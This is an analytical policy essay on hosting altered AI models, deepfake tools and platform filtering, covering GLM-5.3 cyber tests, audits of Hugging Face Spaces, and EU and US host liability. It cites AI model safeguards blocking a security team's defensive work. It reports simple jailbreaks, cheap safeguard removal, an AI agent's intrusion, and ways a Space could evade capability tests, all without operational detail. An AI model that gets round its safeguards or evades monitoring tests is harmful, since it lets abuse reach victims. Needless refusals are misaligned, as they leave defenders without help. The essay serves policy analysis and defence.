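Weidmann is right that an altered model has no criminal purpose of its own. That makes a rule based on intended use hard to apply, but it doesn't show that the models are harmless. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research that found criminals were increasingly using uncensored language models to run malicious services.

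Refusals can also hinder defenders. When an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security team first tried American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. The team then used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to The Stack. This is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that they need models with the safeguards removed, because neither report says the team's copy of GLM-5.2 had been altered in this way.

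### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

The dispute became more serious once open models could carry out difficult attacks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main results:

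| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Take full control of an open-source program | 4% of tasks | 6% of tasks |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the second test, GLM-5.2 had scored zero. In another trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

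Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate test. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think open models are dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, in an assessment published twelve days earlier. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

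Given these results, a host would achieve little by deleting altered copies of GLM-5.3 while leaving the original up, because an attacker could download the original and get past its safeguards most of the time. Deleting altered copies makes more sense for models whose safeguards are hard to bypass without altering the model.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after the release of its weights (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims can seldom tell which model an attacker used. The lack of known attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the longer term.

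### Is removal pointless if copies survive?

An article on Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to improve their defences instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* supports part of this view. It found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Even if every hub removed GLM-5.3, another open model would probably match it before long.

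The argument against removal has two steps. Copies of a model survive after a host deletes it, and therefore deleting it is pointless. The first step is well supported, since users saved thousands of Civitai's models and DeepNude was still on GitHub four years after its creator withdrew it. The second step follows only if harm depends solely on whether a copy exists somewhere. It also depends on three other things:

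- **Ease** is how little time, money and skill a person needs to use the model.
- **Searchability** is whether someone can find the model without already knowing where it is.
- **Scale** is how many people use the model and how much they produce with it.

Availability, by contrast, means only that a sufficiently determined person can get a copy.

The history of fake sexual images suggests that ease of use matters a great deal. Skilled users could make such images in Photoshop long before 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes what changed that year. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with filters and kept the weights private, and the researchers know of no large-scale use of it for sexual images of real people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights with a filter that users could easily turn off, and online communities soon formed to make such images.

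The main US hotline for child sexual exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. Some of that increase may reflect greater awareness, and the reports cover other offences as well as images. The comparison between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion concerns decisions made before release, so it is better evidence for careful release than for removal after copies have spread.

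Civitai's ban is a more direct test of removal. The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face equal about a tenth of the 50,000 models that Civitai deleted. Others probably survive on private computers or other sites, so a tenth is a minimum estimate of how many remain available. The models became harder to find because an ordinary search on Hugging Face no longer found them by name. The archive website largely reversed this for people who knew about it, and Transformer had no difficulty finding models that way. The models also became harder to use for people who had relied on Civitai's site to generate images.

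Nobody has reported how the ban affected the number of new images, the figure that matters most to the victims. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of these images "at least temporarily". That is plausible, but counting deleted models cannot confirm it.

The value of removal also depends on who causes the harm. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 people a month would use a model if it appeared in an ordinary search, and only 200 of them would make the effort to find a hidden copy. If each user makes images of a different victim, removing the model spares 9,800 victims a month. If the danger comes from one skilled attacker who could shut down a hospital, that person is probably among the 200, so removal probably wouldn't stop the attack.

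Removal is therefore more promising against image abuse, where many users act on impulse, than against skilled hackers. It might still stop inexperienced attackers, the people Woodward worries about.

Researchers could measure each of these effects separately:

| Effect | How to measure it | Evidence from Civitai's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Search other sites for the deleted files' fingerprints | At least a tenth were on Hugging Face within about two months |
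| Ease | Time volunteers as they find and run a harmless stand-in model | No measurement |
| Searchability | Run the same searches before and after the removal | Names no longer found the models on Hugging Face, but the archive site did |
| Scale | Compare downloads of all copies, and victims' reports of new images, before and after | Nearly 15 million downloads before the ban, but no comparable figure afterwards |

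Hosts already hold much of this information, including what people search for and how often they download each model. A before-and-after comparison would also need to allow for general growth in fake images. If reports of them rise by 20 percent after a ban but would have risen by 50 percent without it, the ban may still have worked. Comparing images made with the banned models to images made with other tools could help separate the ban's effect from that growth.

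Some evidence suggests that a few publishers or models account for most of the supply, which would make removal easier to enforce. Sokhansanj found that the top 5 percent of publishers of altered language models received more than 60 percent of the downloads. Kamachee and colleagues found that, among open video generators, variants of the Wan 2.x family made up about 62 percent of the search results for sexual models on Civitai and a site that archives its models. A host could start with the dominant publishers and model families, then check whether users moved to others.

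Advance notice makes removal less effective. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. Civitai later added a private storage feature that let users keep models after they were deleted. Publishers deserve a chance to object, but a host can block everyone else's downloads while it considers an objection, much as PyPI quarantines suspicious packages.

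A host can also restrict a model without removing it, such as by keeping it out of search results and trending lists or requiring an account to download it. These steps suit altered language models better than sexual models of real people, because researchers and security teams can still get the models they need. Requiring an account adds little if the host does not verify who the user is, and Gorwa and Veale call such measures "friction theatre". Keeping a model out of search results does not depend on identifying users.

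## When the host also runs the model

A host that runs a model supplies the computer that produces each output, so it can refuse individual requests, whereas a host that only stores the model can only offer or withdraw the file. Copies that remain after a model is withdrawn also matter less here, because someone who uses the model in a browser has no copy and may not own a computer that could run one.

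A website does not always show who is running the model. A model's page on Hugging Face may have a box for trying out the model, but requests entered there may go to another company's machines.

### Who can stop a request

Someone who edits a photograph with an online tool opens the tool, perhaps after logging in, then uploads the picture and types an instruction. A program passes both to the model and displays the picture that comes back. The people who operate the tool can step in at four points:

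- **The account:** they can block a user who keeps misusing the tool, provided that users have to log in.
- **The prompt:** they can refuse an instruction before the model sees it. This takes little computing, but users can reword the instruction or write it in another language.
- **The input image:** they can reject some pictures, such as those that appear to show a child. An ordinary photograph of an adult reveals nothing about what the user wants to do with it.
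- **The output:** they can check the finished picture before the user sees it. This catches requests with innocent wording, but only after the model has done the work.

Who operates these controls depends on how the model runs. On a Space, the author writes the program and Hugging Face supplies the machine. With a cloud endpoint, a customer rents a machine that runs a chosen model and sends it requests from their own software. A third-party inference service runs popular models on its own machines and charges for each request, which may come from a Space or another website.

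| Control | Space | Cloud endpoint | Third-party inference service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts, input images and outputs | The author, in the Space's code | The customer, or the cloud provider if it puts a filter in front of the model | The service, or the website that sends it the request |
| Blocking one user | The author or Hugging Face, if the user has logged in | The customer | Usually the website, because the service may see only the website's account |
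| Switching off the tool | The author or Hugging Face | The customer or the cloud provider | The service |

In a thread on one Space, *[Ethics] Concern about generating photorealistic human video*, a visitor asked a video generator's developers to check users' text for harmful requests. The developers replied that they had looked at some of the inputs, found a few "too inappropriate" and added Perspective API, an outside service that scores text for abusive language. Whether a Space has such a check can depend on its developers, and others may ignore a request like this or never receive one.

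### The AI Forensics audit

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, measured how many authors had added filters. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests, which the group published on July 28.

For the code review, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 generative tasks on June 25, up to 100 per task. A language model, GLM-5.2, then read the source code of the nearly 500 that output images or video. Only 3 percent, about 15 Spaces, showed any sign of checking outputs, and none checked prompts or input images. The few with a check mostly used SafetyChecker, a filter for explicit images that comes with Stable Diffusion.

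The true share of Spaces with a filter may be somewhat higher. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that the language model may have misjudged some Spaces, and they give no error rate. The review also could not detect filters outside a Space's own code. A Space that sends its requests to an outside service may rely on that service's filter, and older versions of Stable Diffusion can load SafetyChecker automatically even if the Space's code doesn't refer to it. Even if the review missed four out of five filters, about 85 percent of these popular Spaces would still have no filter.

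The researchers next tested whether the models could produce nude pictures of a given person, since missing filters would matter little if they could not. They chose nine models used by the image-editing Spaces at the top of Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plain instruction to show her topless. Seven of the nine complied. The researchers did not try other wordings, so the other two might also comply if asked differently.

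Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole hub, but visitors are likely to find these nine first. By contrast, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan. Google and OpenAI control both the model and the program around it, so they don't depend on an outside author to add a filter.

The third test measured demand. The researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which looked like ordinary tools but never generated anything. Each Space recorded the user's request and returned an error message. In a week, the Spaces logged 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. Another language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

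| Requests | Reported share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About 61 percent of all requests were to undress or sexualise someone, and 95 percent of the people targeted were women. The other requests were mostly routine, such as removing a background.

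Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6 percent of requests. Many of the downloadable deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted were of celebrities, partly because making such a model requires collecting pictures of the person and training on them. An image editor needs only one photograph, so a user can target a classmate or a neighbour as easily as an actress.

These figures are good evidence that many people try to use image-editing Spaces in this way, but they do not show how many. The researchers logged no accounts or internet addresses, to protect users' privacy, so one person could have sent dozens of requests. The error message may have encouraged repeat attempts, because a user who thought the tool had misunderstood could reword the instruction and try again. Each new wording would presumably count as a distinct request.

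The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated, or whether the real people had agreed to the edits.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 percent a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. A Space labeled a "nudifier" surely receives a higher share. But an established photo editor with many regular users could receive a lower one, since people who want to remove a background may return to a tool that worked before. People whose requests ChatGPT has refused are more likely to try an unfamiliar Space.

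Hugging Face also helps people find these tools. A search for image-editing Spaces tagged "not safe for work" returned some that undress people. Users had also posted comparisons of undressing services, with scores for how well each preserved the person's face. Hugging Face could remove such Spaces and posts from its search results without filtering any requests.

### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Both statements come from a WIRED article that Senator Maggie Hassan cited in a July 30, 2026, letter to the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue.

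Hassan is the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The committee announced the letter in Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses AI Model Platform on Need to Combat Nonconsensual Deepfakes*. In the letter itself, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Hassan asked Hugging Face:

- what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public
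- how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make sexual images without consent, and how many it had removed
- whether it had tried to filter prompts or outputs, and what technical limits had stopped it
- which duties belonged to Hugging Face, the Space's author, the model's developer and any outside service
- how a person depicted in such an image could notify the company

Hassan asked for answers by August 20, but Hugging Face does not appear to have published any. In France, the High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported the referral on the day of Hassan's letter.

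The claim about technical limits is plausible if it means that no single filter could work for every Space, because a Space can run almost any program. One may accept a typed sentence, another a drawing, and a third may encrypt its data so that nobody between the visitor and the program can read it. Hugging Face supplies the machine but has no single place where it could expect to find a readable prompt. Many Spaces also have nothing to do with images.

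A host does not have to read every request, however. It can test what each Space is able to do, much as a scanner examines a file before anyone downloads it. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, describe a system that does this. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Software sends the Space a test picture with an instruction to undress the person in it.
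2. One program compares the faces in the original and the result, to check whether they show the same person.
3. Another program checks whether the result is sexual.
4. If both answers are yes, the system reports the Space.

The face comparison matters because some people make sexual images lawfully, for example of invented characters. A test that checked only for nudity would also report the tools they use.

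Software can run this test only on Spaces that accept requests from other programs. Of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces, 83 percent use Gradio, a toolkit for building AI demos that normally allows such requests. According to AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the group had a working prototype by August 5, about a week after the audit came out. It found several Spaces that could undress people in images.

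The prototype is good evidence that Hugging Face could test most of its popular image editors, but weaker evidence of how accurate the tests would be, because Bouchaud and Faddoul report no error rates. They also list some gaps. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A nudity detector can miss pictures that sexualise a clothed person. The system also misses tools that create a celebrity's likeness from a name instead of an input picture.

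A dishonest author could defeat the test with code that recognises the test picture and returns an error. Hugging Face would need to vary its pictures and repeat the test whenever the Space's code changed. If the Space relied on an outside service, its behaviour could change without new code, so Hugging Face would also have to run the test on a schedule.

Hugging Face would then have to decide what to do with the Spaces that failed. Seven of the nine models in the audit could edit a photo to undress someone, but people also use them to restore old photographs. Removing every Space that runs them would take away most of the leading image editors. For each failed Space, Hugging Face could instead give its author a week to add an output filter. It would keep the Space out of search results during that week and then test it again.

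Hugging Face has owned the Gradio toolkit since 2021, so it could also build an output filter into the parts that display images and leave it on by default. Many authors probably have no filter because they never thought to add one, and the default would cover them. An author who wanted to offer a nudifier would turn the filter off, but Hugging Face could then concentrate its tests on the Spaces where authors had done so.

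### Filters on cloud catalogues

Cloud providers already filter requests to some models that other companies developed. In 2025, their defaults depended mostly on whether the provider or the customer managed the machine:

| Provider | Filter on by default | Customer had to add a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Language models that customers called through its serverless service | Models on a dedicated machine that the customer rented |
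| Google | Llama models that Google ran as a service | Open models that customers deployed themselves |
| Amazon | No general content filter on third-party models in its Bedrock service | Bedrock models, through filters called guardrails |

Customers could turn off the default filters at Microsoft and Google. Any of the three companies may have changed its settings since then.

Microsoft and Google could filter by default because requests reached them in a format they had defined. When a customer managed the machine, the provider left filtering to the customer. A Space is closer to the customer-managed arrangement because its author's program receives the request. The catalogues are therefore some precedent for leaving filtering to the author when a Space runs unusual code. They are a much weaker precedent for Gradio Spaces, where most requests have a similar structure, or for requests that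 Hugging Face's own website sends to an inference service.

The default filters at Microsoft and Google also mainly covered text. A text filter could have caught the plain instruction in the audit, but not a request that relied on a suggestive picture and a vague prompt. For an image editor, a host would need to check the output as well.

### What filtering would cost

Any filter sometimes blocks harmless requests. When a filter scans for malicious files, most alerts are false because almost every upload is harmless. But on an image editor like the ones AI Forensics set up, most requests were ones a filter should block.

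Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of the requests it is meant to stop and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others. The table applies it to the 1,081 requests in the audit and to an invented tool that receives one harmful request in every thousand:

| | Requests in the audit | Invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,081 | 10,000 |
| Requests the filter should stop | 655 | 10 |
| Correctly blocked | 590 | 9 |
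| Wrongly blocked | 9 | 200 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 98% | 4% |

The same filter would almost always be right on the first tool and almost always wrong on the second. That is a reason to start with image editors instead of filtering the whole platform, and it makes Hugging Face's objection to platform-wide filtering less important.

The number of wrongly blocked requests also depends on how the filter defines a sexual image. On Techdirt's *nudification* page, Mike Masnick criticises a Minnesota law against such tools for including the inner thigh in its definition of "intimate parts" and for applying even when the person has consented. A filter with the same definition would presumably block many swimwear and sports photographs. A narrower definition would let through some of the degrading edits Bouchaud and Faddoul describe, in which the woman stays dressed.

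No filter can detect whether the person in an image consented to the edit. If an adult made a nude edit of her own photograph, the filter would treat it the same as one made without her consent. A host could allow such edits for users who prove that the picture shows them, but it would then have to collect identity documents or live photographs from people making intimate images. Most hosts would reasonably refuse those edits instead, and the people affected could still run a model on their own computers.

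Refusals do more harm in some kinds of work than in others. Someone whose photo edit is refused loses a few minutes, but the refusals that hindered Hugging Face's security team in July came during an emergency, while the team was responding to an intrusion. An autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, according to Bada (2026) in *Piraté par un agent IA, Hugging Face a dû se défendre*.

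The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that companies and governments may adopt foreign models if American ones seem unreliable. This is a good argument against broad filters on questions about hacking, but it hardly applies to a filter that stops an image editor from undressing people, since security teams have no need to do that.

Filtering also affects privacy, though visitors to a Space already have less privacy than they may assume. The video generator's developers read some of their users' inputs, and AI Forensics recorded requests for a week. Any Space author could do the same and keep the uploaded photographs. An automatic filter that checks a picture and immediately deletes its copy would add little to that risk. The risk is larger if the filter sends the picture to another company or if the host keeps blocked pictures as evidence.

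Checks on cloud endpoints need more care. A hospital may rent a dedicated machine so that nobody else sees its patients' records, and it would object if the provider read every request. The provider could let such a customer run the filter on the customer's own machine, and check only who the customer is and which model they deploy.

Researchers sometimes need to send harmful requests to test a model. AI Forensics did so with its synthetic picture, and an effective filter would have blocked the test. Hugging Face could let approved researchers turn off the filter in private Spaces that nobody else can open. The company should not decide alone who qualifies, because some of the most useful research examines Hugging Face itself.

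Some people blocked by a filter will look for another tool. They could download an image-editing model and run it at home, but they would need a suitable computer and some skill. They could also copy a Space's code, delete the filter and publish the result as a new Space. Hugging Face would therefore have to test copies as well as originals before they appear in its search results.

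## What the law requires of hosts

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the law usually protects a host that stores other people's uploads until the host learns that a particular upload is illegal. The host must then remove the upload or block access to it. United States law is more lenient and often lets a host leave a harmful file up after a warning, although many sites must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. All these rules fit stored files better than running models. A host that runs a model may have duties before anyone complains, but courts have not settled when.

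### Conditional immunity under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online intermediaries, and it has applied in full since February 17, 2024. It defines a hosting service as one that stores information that its users provide, at their request. A model hub stores model files, Spaces and descriptions for its users, so a hub with users in the EU is a hosting service under the Act.

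Article 6 protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content it does not know about. Once the host learns of the content, it keeps the protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove it or block access. The article gives no deadline in hours. In a claim for damages, a host can also lose protection if it knew facts that made the illegality obvious. The host has no such protection for models it publishes itself. A court can order a removal even when the host is not liable.

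Hosts mostly learn of illegal content through reports. Article 16 requires every host to accept them electronically, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone sends the exact address of the content, the reasons it is illegal, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith. Reports of child sexual abuse can be anonymous.
2. The host acknowledges the report and decides what to do in a timely, careful and non-arbitrary way.
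3. If a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the report counts as knowledge.
4. The host informs the person who reported the content. If it removes or restricts an upload, it also gives the publisher its reasons.

A scanner's alert is much weaker evidence of knowledge than a good report, because most alerts are false alarms. Hugging Face's alert on the model that Ali described in May 2026 therefore probably did not give the company knowledge in the legal sense, but a report explaining what the model did probably would.

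Article 8 forbids EU governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. Hosts may still check voluntarily, and under Article 7 they do not lose their immunity just for doing so. Hugging Face could therefore test its image-editing Spaces without legal risk from the testing itself. But if a test showed that a Space undressed people in photos, Hugging Face would know and have to act. A cautious company therefore has a reason not to test, since it can lawfully remain unaware of what its Spaces do.

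It is less clear whether Article 6 covers a model that the host runs. The article protects hosts that store information provided by users, and no user uploaded the picture that a Space generates. Hugging Face could answer that the author provided the program, the visitor provided the prompt, and the company only rented out a machine. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a host loses protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Having staff choose Spaces to promote is more active than renting out machines automatically, which is fairly passive.

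Data protection law can impose duties before content is published. In *Russmedia*, decided on December 2, 2025, the Court of Justice considered a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. It held that the website could not use its hosting immunity to avoid its data protection duties. The site should have identified advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person described or had a legal basis for publishing. A model made to produce nude pictures of a named woman raises a similar problem. If courts extended the ruling to model hubs, a hub would have to check such models before making them public.

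### Online platform or marketplace?

A hosting service is also an online platform if it distributes its users' information to the public. Public repositories fit this definition, but private ones do not. It is less clear whether a cloud catalogue fits if it contains only models the provider has chosen.

Platforms have extra duties. They must let publishers appeal against removals, give priority to reports from approved organisations and explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, which would include a trending list. They must also suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal content, after a warning. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from most of these duties.

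The suspension rule might have applied to the accounts that copied Civitai's deepfake models to Hugging Face. But it required the models to be *manifestly* illegal, which was hard to show before the EU banned systems of this kind.

A marketplace is a platform where consumers can make contracts with traders. It must collect each trader's name, address and proof of identity. The Act's closest equivalent to a recall applies when a marketplace learns that a trader has sold an illegal product. The marketplace must then notify consumers who bought the product in the previous six months, if it has their contact details.

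Most model hubs are probably not marketplaces, because many of their publishers are researchers or hobbyists who give models away, and users can download most models without an account. A site that sold models to consumers would be a marketplace. Someone who bought a malicious model there would have a right to be notified, but someone who downloaded the same file for free from an ordinary hub would not.

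The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Hugging Face does not appear to be on the Commission's list.

### Who is the provider of a model on a hub

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, assigns duties by role. A **provider** develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, even free of charge. A **distributor** is another business in the supply chain that makes a system available. A **deployer** is anyone who uses a system, except for private, non-professional purposes.

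| Situation | Provider | Host's position |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory uploads a general-purpose model | The laboratory | Stores the model |
| Someone publishes a Space | Normally the Space's author | Stores and runs it |
| A company builds a hub model into its own product | The company, for that product | Usually no role in the product |
| The host releases its own model or Space | The host | Has a provider's duties |

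The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support the first row. In one of their examples, a developer who uploads a model to a repository hosted by another organisation counts as the provider. Providers' duties began to apply on August 2, 2025. PPC Land notes that open-source models can qualify for exemptions from some transparency duties.

Under the same guidelines, someone who changes a general-purpose model normally counts as the provider of a new model only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so neither the publisher nor the host of an "abliterated" copy would have duties under these rules.

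A hub could arguably be a distributor, since a business can make a system available without charging for it. This has little practical effect so far, because the Act's duties for distributors cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU has also postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

The AI Act also leaves the Digital Services Act's immunity in place. The AI Act exempts most open-source systems, but the law firm Paul Weiss points out that the exemption does not cover prohibited practices.

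### The ban on nudification systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, added two prohibitions to the AI Act. One concerns AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

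A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system in either of two cases:

- The system is intended to make such material.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The second case closely matches what AI Forensics found on Hugging Face in July. A provider whose editor still undresses people when given a plain instruction is probably breaking the law, even if the editor's description mentions only photo restoration. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

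Under the AI Act, the author of a Space is a provider who has "placed it on the market" only if they supply it in the course of a commercial activity, so a student's free Space may fall outside that phrase. The ban also covers "putting into service", which need not be commercial but means supplying a system to a deployer or for one's own use. Someone who uses a Space at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is not a deployer, because the use is private, but national criminal law may apply to them.

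The ban does not mention hosts. It covers a system's first release and use, not later distribution, so Hugging Face does not break it merely by storing someone else's system. Renting out the machine that runs the system probably doesn't make the company a provider, as long as it did not develop the system or release it under its own name.

A regulator might argue otherwise from the amendment's recitals (its introductory notes), where the European Union expects providers that keep control of a system "through a platform or a web interface" to do more, such as offering a way to report misuse and following it up. Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes a similar expectation in the Commission's guidelines on the earlier bans. Hugging Face has that kind of control over Spaces, since it can switch them off. But both passages are about providers, and control alone does not make a host a provider.

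The ban therefore affects hosts mainly through the Digital Services Act. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, also reads the two laws together. If a woman reports a Space that undresses people, the ban now gives her a clear reason why the Space is illegal, and Hugging Face risks losing its immunity if it ignores her. She would still need another law that makes the host liable, because losing immunity does not create liability by itself.

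The ban is harder to apply to a downloadable model. The AI Act regulates "systems", and its recitals treat a model as one component, which becomes a system only when something else, such as a user interface, is added. A file that teaches an image generator one actress's face may therefore fall outside the ban until someone combines it with other software. The amendment's recitals weigh against this reading, because they mention open-source releases when discussing what a provider can reasonably do after people get around its safeguards.

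AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, argued before the amendment passed that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly reflects this position by requiring reasonable rather than perfect safeguards, but providers must consider misuse that needs no significant technical change. A filter that users can turn off with one line of code, like the one in the original Stable Diffusion, would be hard to defend as reasonable.

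Stan reported that critics say the ban misses its target because the tools are on Hugging Face and need not be apps. The critics are right about hosts and may be right about downloadable weights, but a Hugging Face Space has an interface and runs in the browser, so it counts as an AI system whether or not it is called an app. The Commission could settle some of these points in its guidelines on the ban. The draft is open for consultation until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

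### Open repositories and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software, entered into force on December 10, 2024. Duties to report serious security problems have applied since September 11, 2026, and most other duties start on December 11, 2027. The Act's duties fall mainly on manufacturers, the businesses that commercially supply a product under their own name.

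Under Recital 20, merely hosting software in an open repository such as PyPI or Hugging Face, including through a package manager, does not count as making it available on the market. The operator becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. A hub that only stores someone else's vulnerable code therefore has no duty under this Act to fix it.

The Act also creates the role of open-source steward, an organisation other than the manufacturer that gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that looks after a widely used library is a typical example. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some actively exploited flaws, but authorities cannot fine them.

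Hugging Face might be either a steward or a manufacturer for software it maintains, such as Transformers. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to disclose a fixed flaw and its severity once an update is available, and may delay only for good reason, to give users time to install it. Stewards have no equally specific duty. The difference would have mattered for the Transformers flaw that Hugging Face fixed in March 2026, well before publishing an advisory, if this rule had applied then.

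Manufacturers must report faster when attackers are already using a flaw, with an early warning due within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Nobody has reported attacks that used the Transformers flaw, so this rule would not have applied even if it had been in force.

Companies that build products from downloaded parts will have to exercise due diligence in checking those parts. This could lead them to examine hub models more carefully. However, the Act defines software as computer code, which describes a repository's Python files better than its weights.

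### Section 230 and models that the host runs

In the United States, the main protection for hosts is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Unlike the EU's immunity, this protection does not end when the host receives a warning. A federal appeals court ruled this way in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), where the company had been slow to remove false posts after complaints. Section 230 does not block federal criminal cases or intellectual property claims.

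*Diep v. Apple* (2024) involved facts similar to those of a malicious model upload. The plaintiffs lost money after downloading a fake cryptocurrency wallet from Apple's App Store. The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Apple from claims over hosting the app but not from claims over its own statements that the store was safe, although those claims failed for other reasons. Hugging Face could probably use the same defence if it were sued by someone whose computer was infected by an uploaded file. It would have less protection if the victim had relied on the company's own assurance that the file was safe.

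Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's algorithmic recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one appeals court held that it does not, because the recommendations were the platform's own speech. Another appeals court ruled for the platform in a similar dispute, *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). Someone who found the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter at the top of Hugging Face's trending list might therefore have a claim in one part of the country but not in another.

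Running a model raises a different difficulty. Section 230 protects a service only for information that comes entirely from someone else. A company that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information can be liable for it. When a Space undresses a woman in a photograph, at least four parties contribute:

- The visitor supplies the photograph and the instruction.
- The author writes the program.
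- The model's developer trains the weights.
- Hugging Face supplies the computer that produces the picture.

Hugging Face would argue that it is a neutral supplier because its machines run whatever program the author uploads. *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) gives that argument some support. The court asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content illegal, and a machine that treats every program alike contributes little to that.

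The victim would answer that the picture did not exist until the host's computer made it, so nobody else "provided" it. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content, but his remark was not a ruling. The neutral-supplier argument seems stronger for an ordinary Space than for a model that the host selects, runs and offers on its own page.

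### The Take It Down Act and state laws

The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required covered platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

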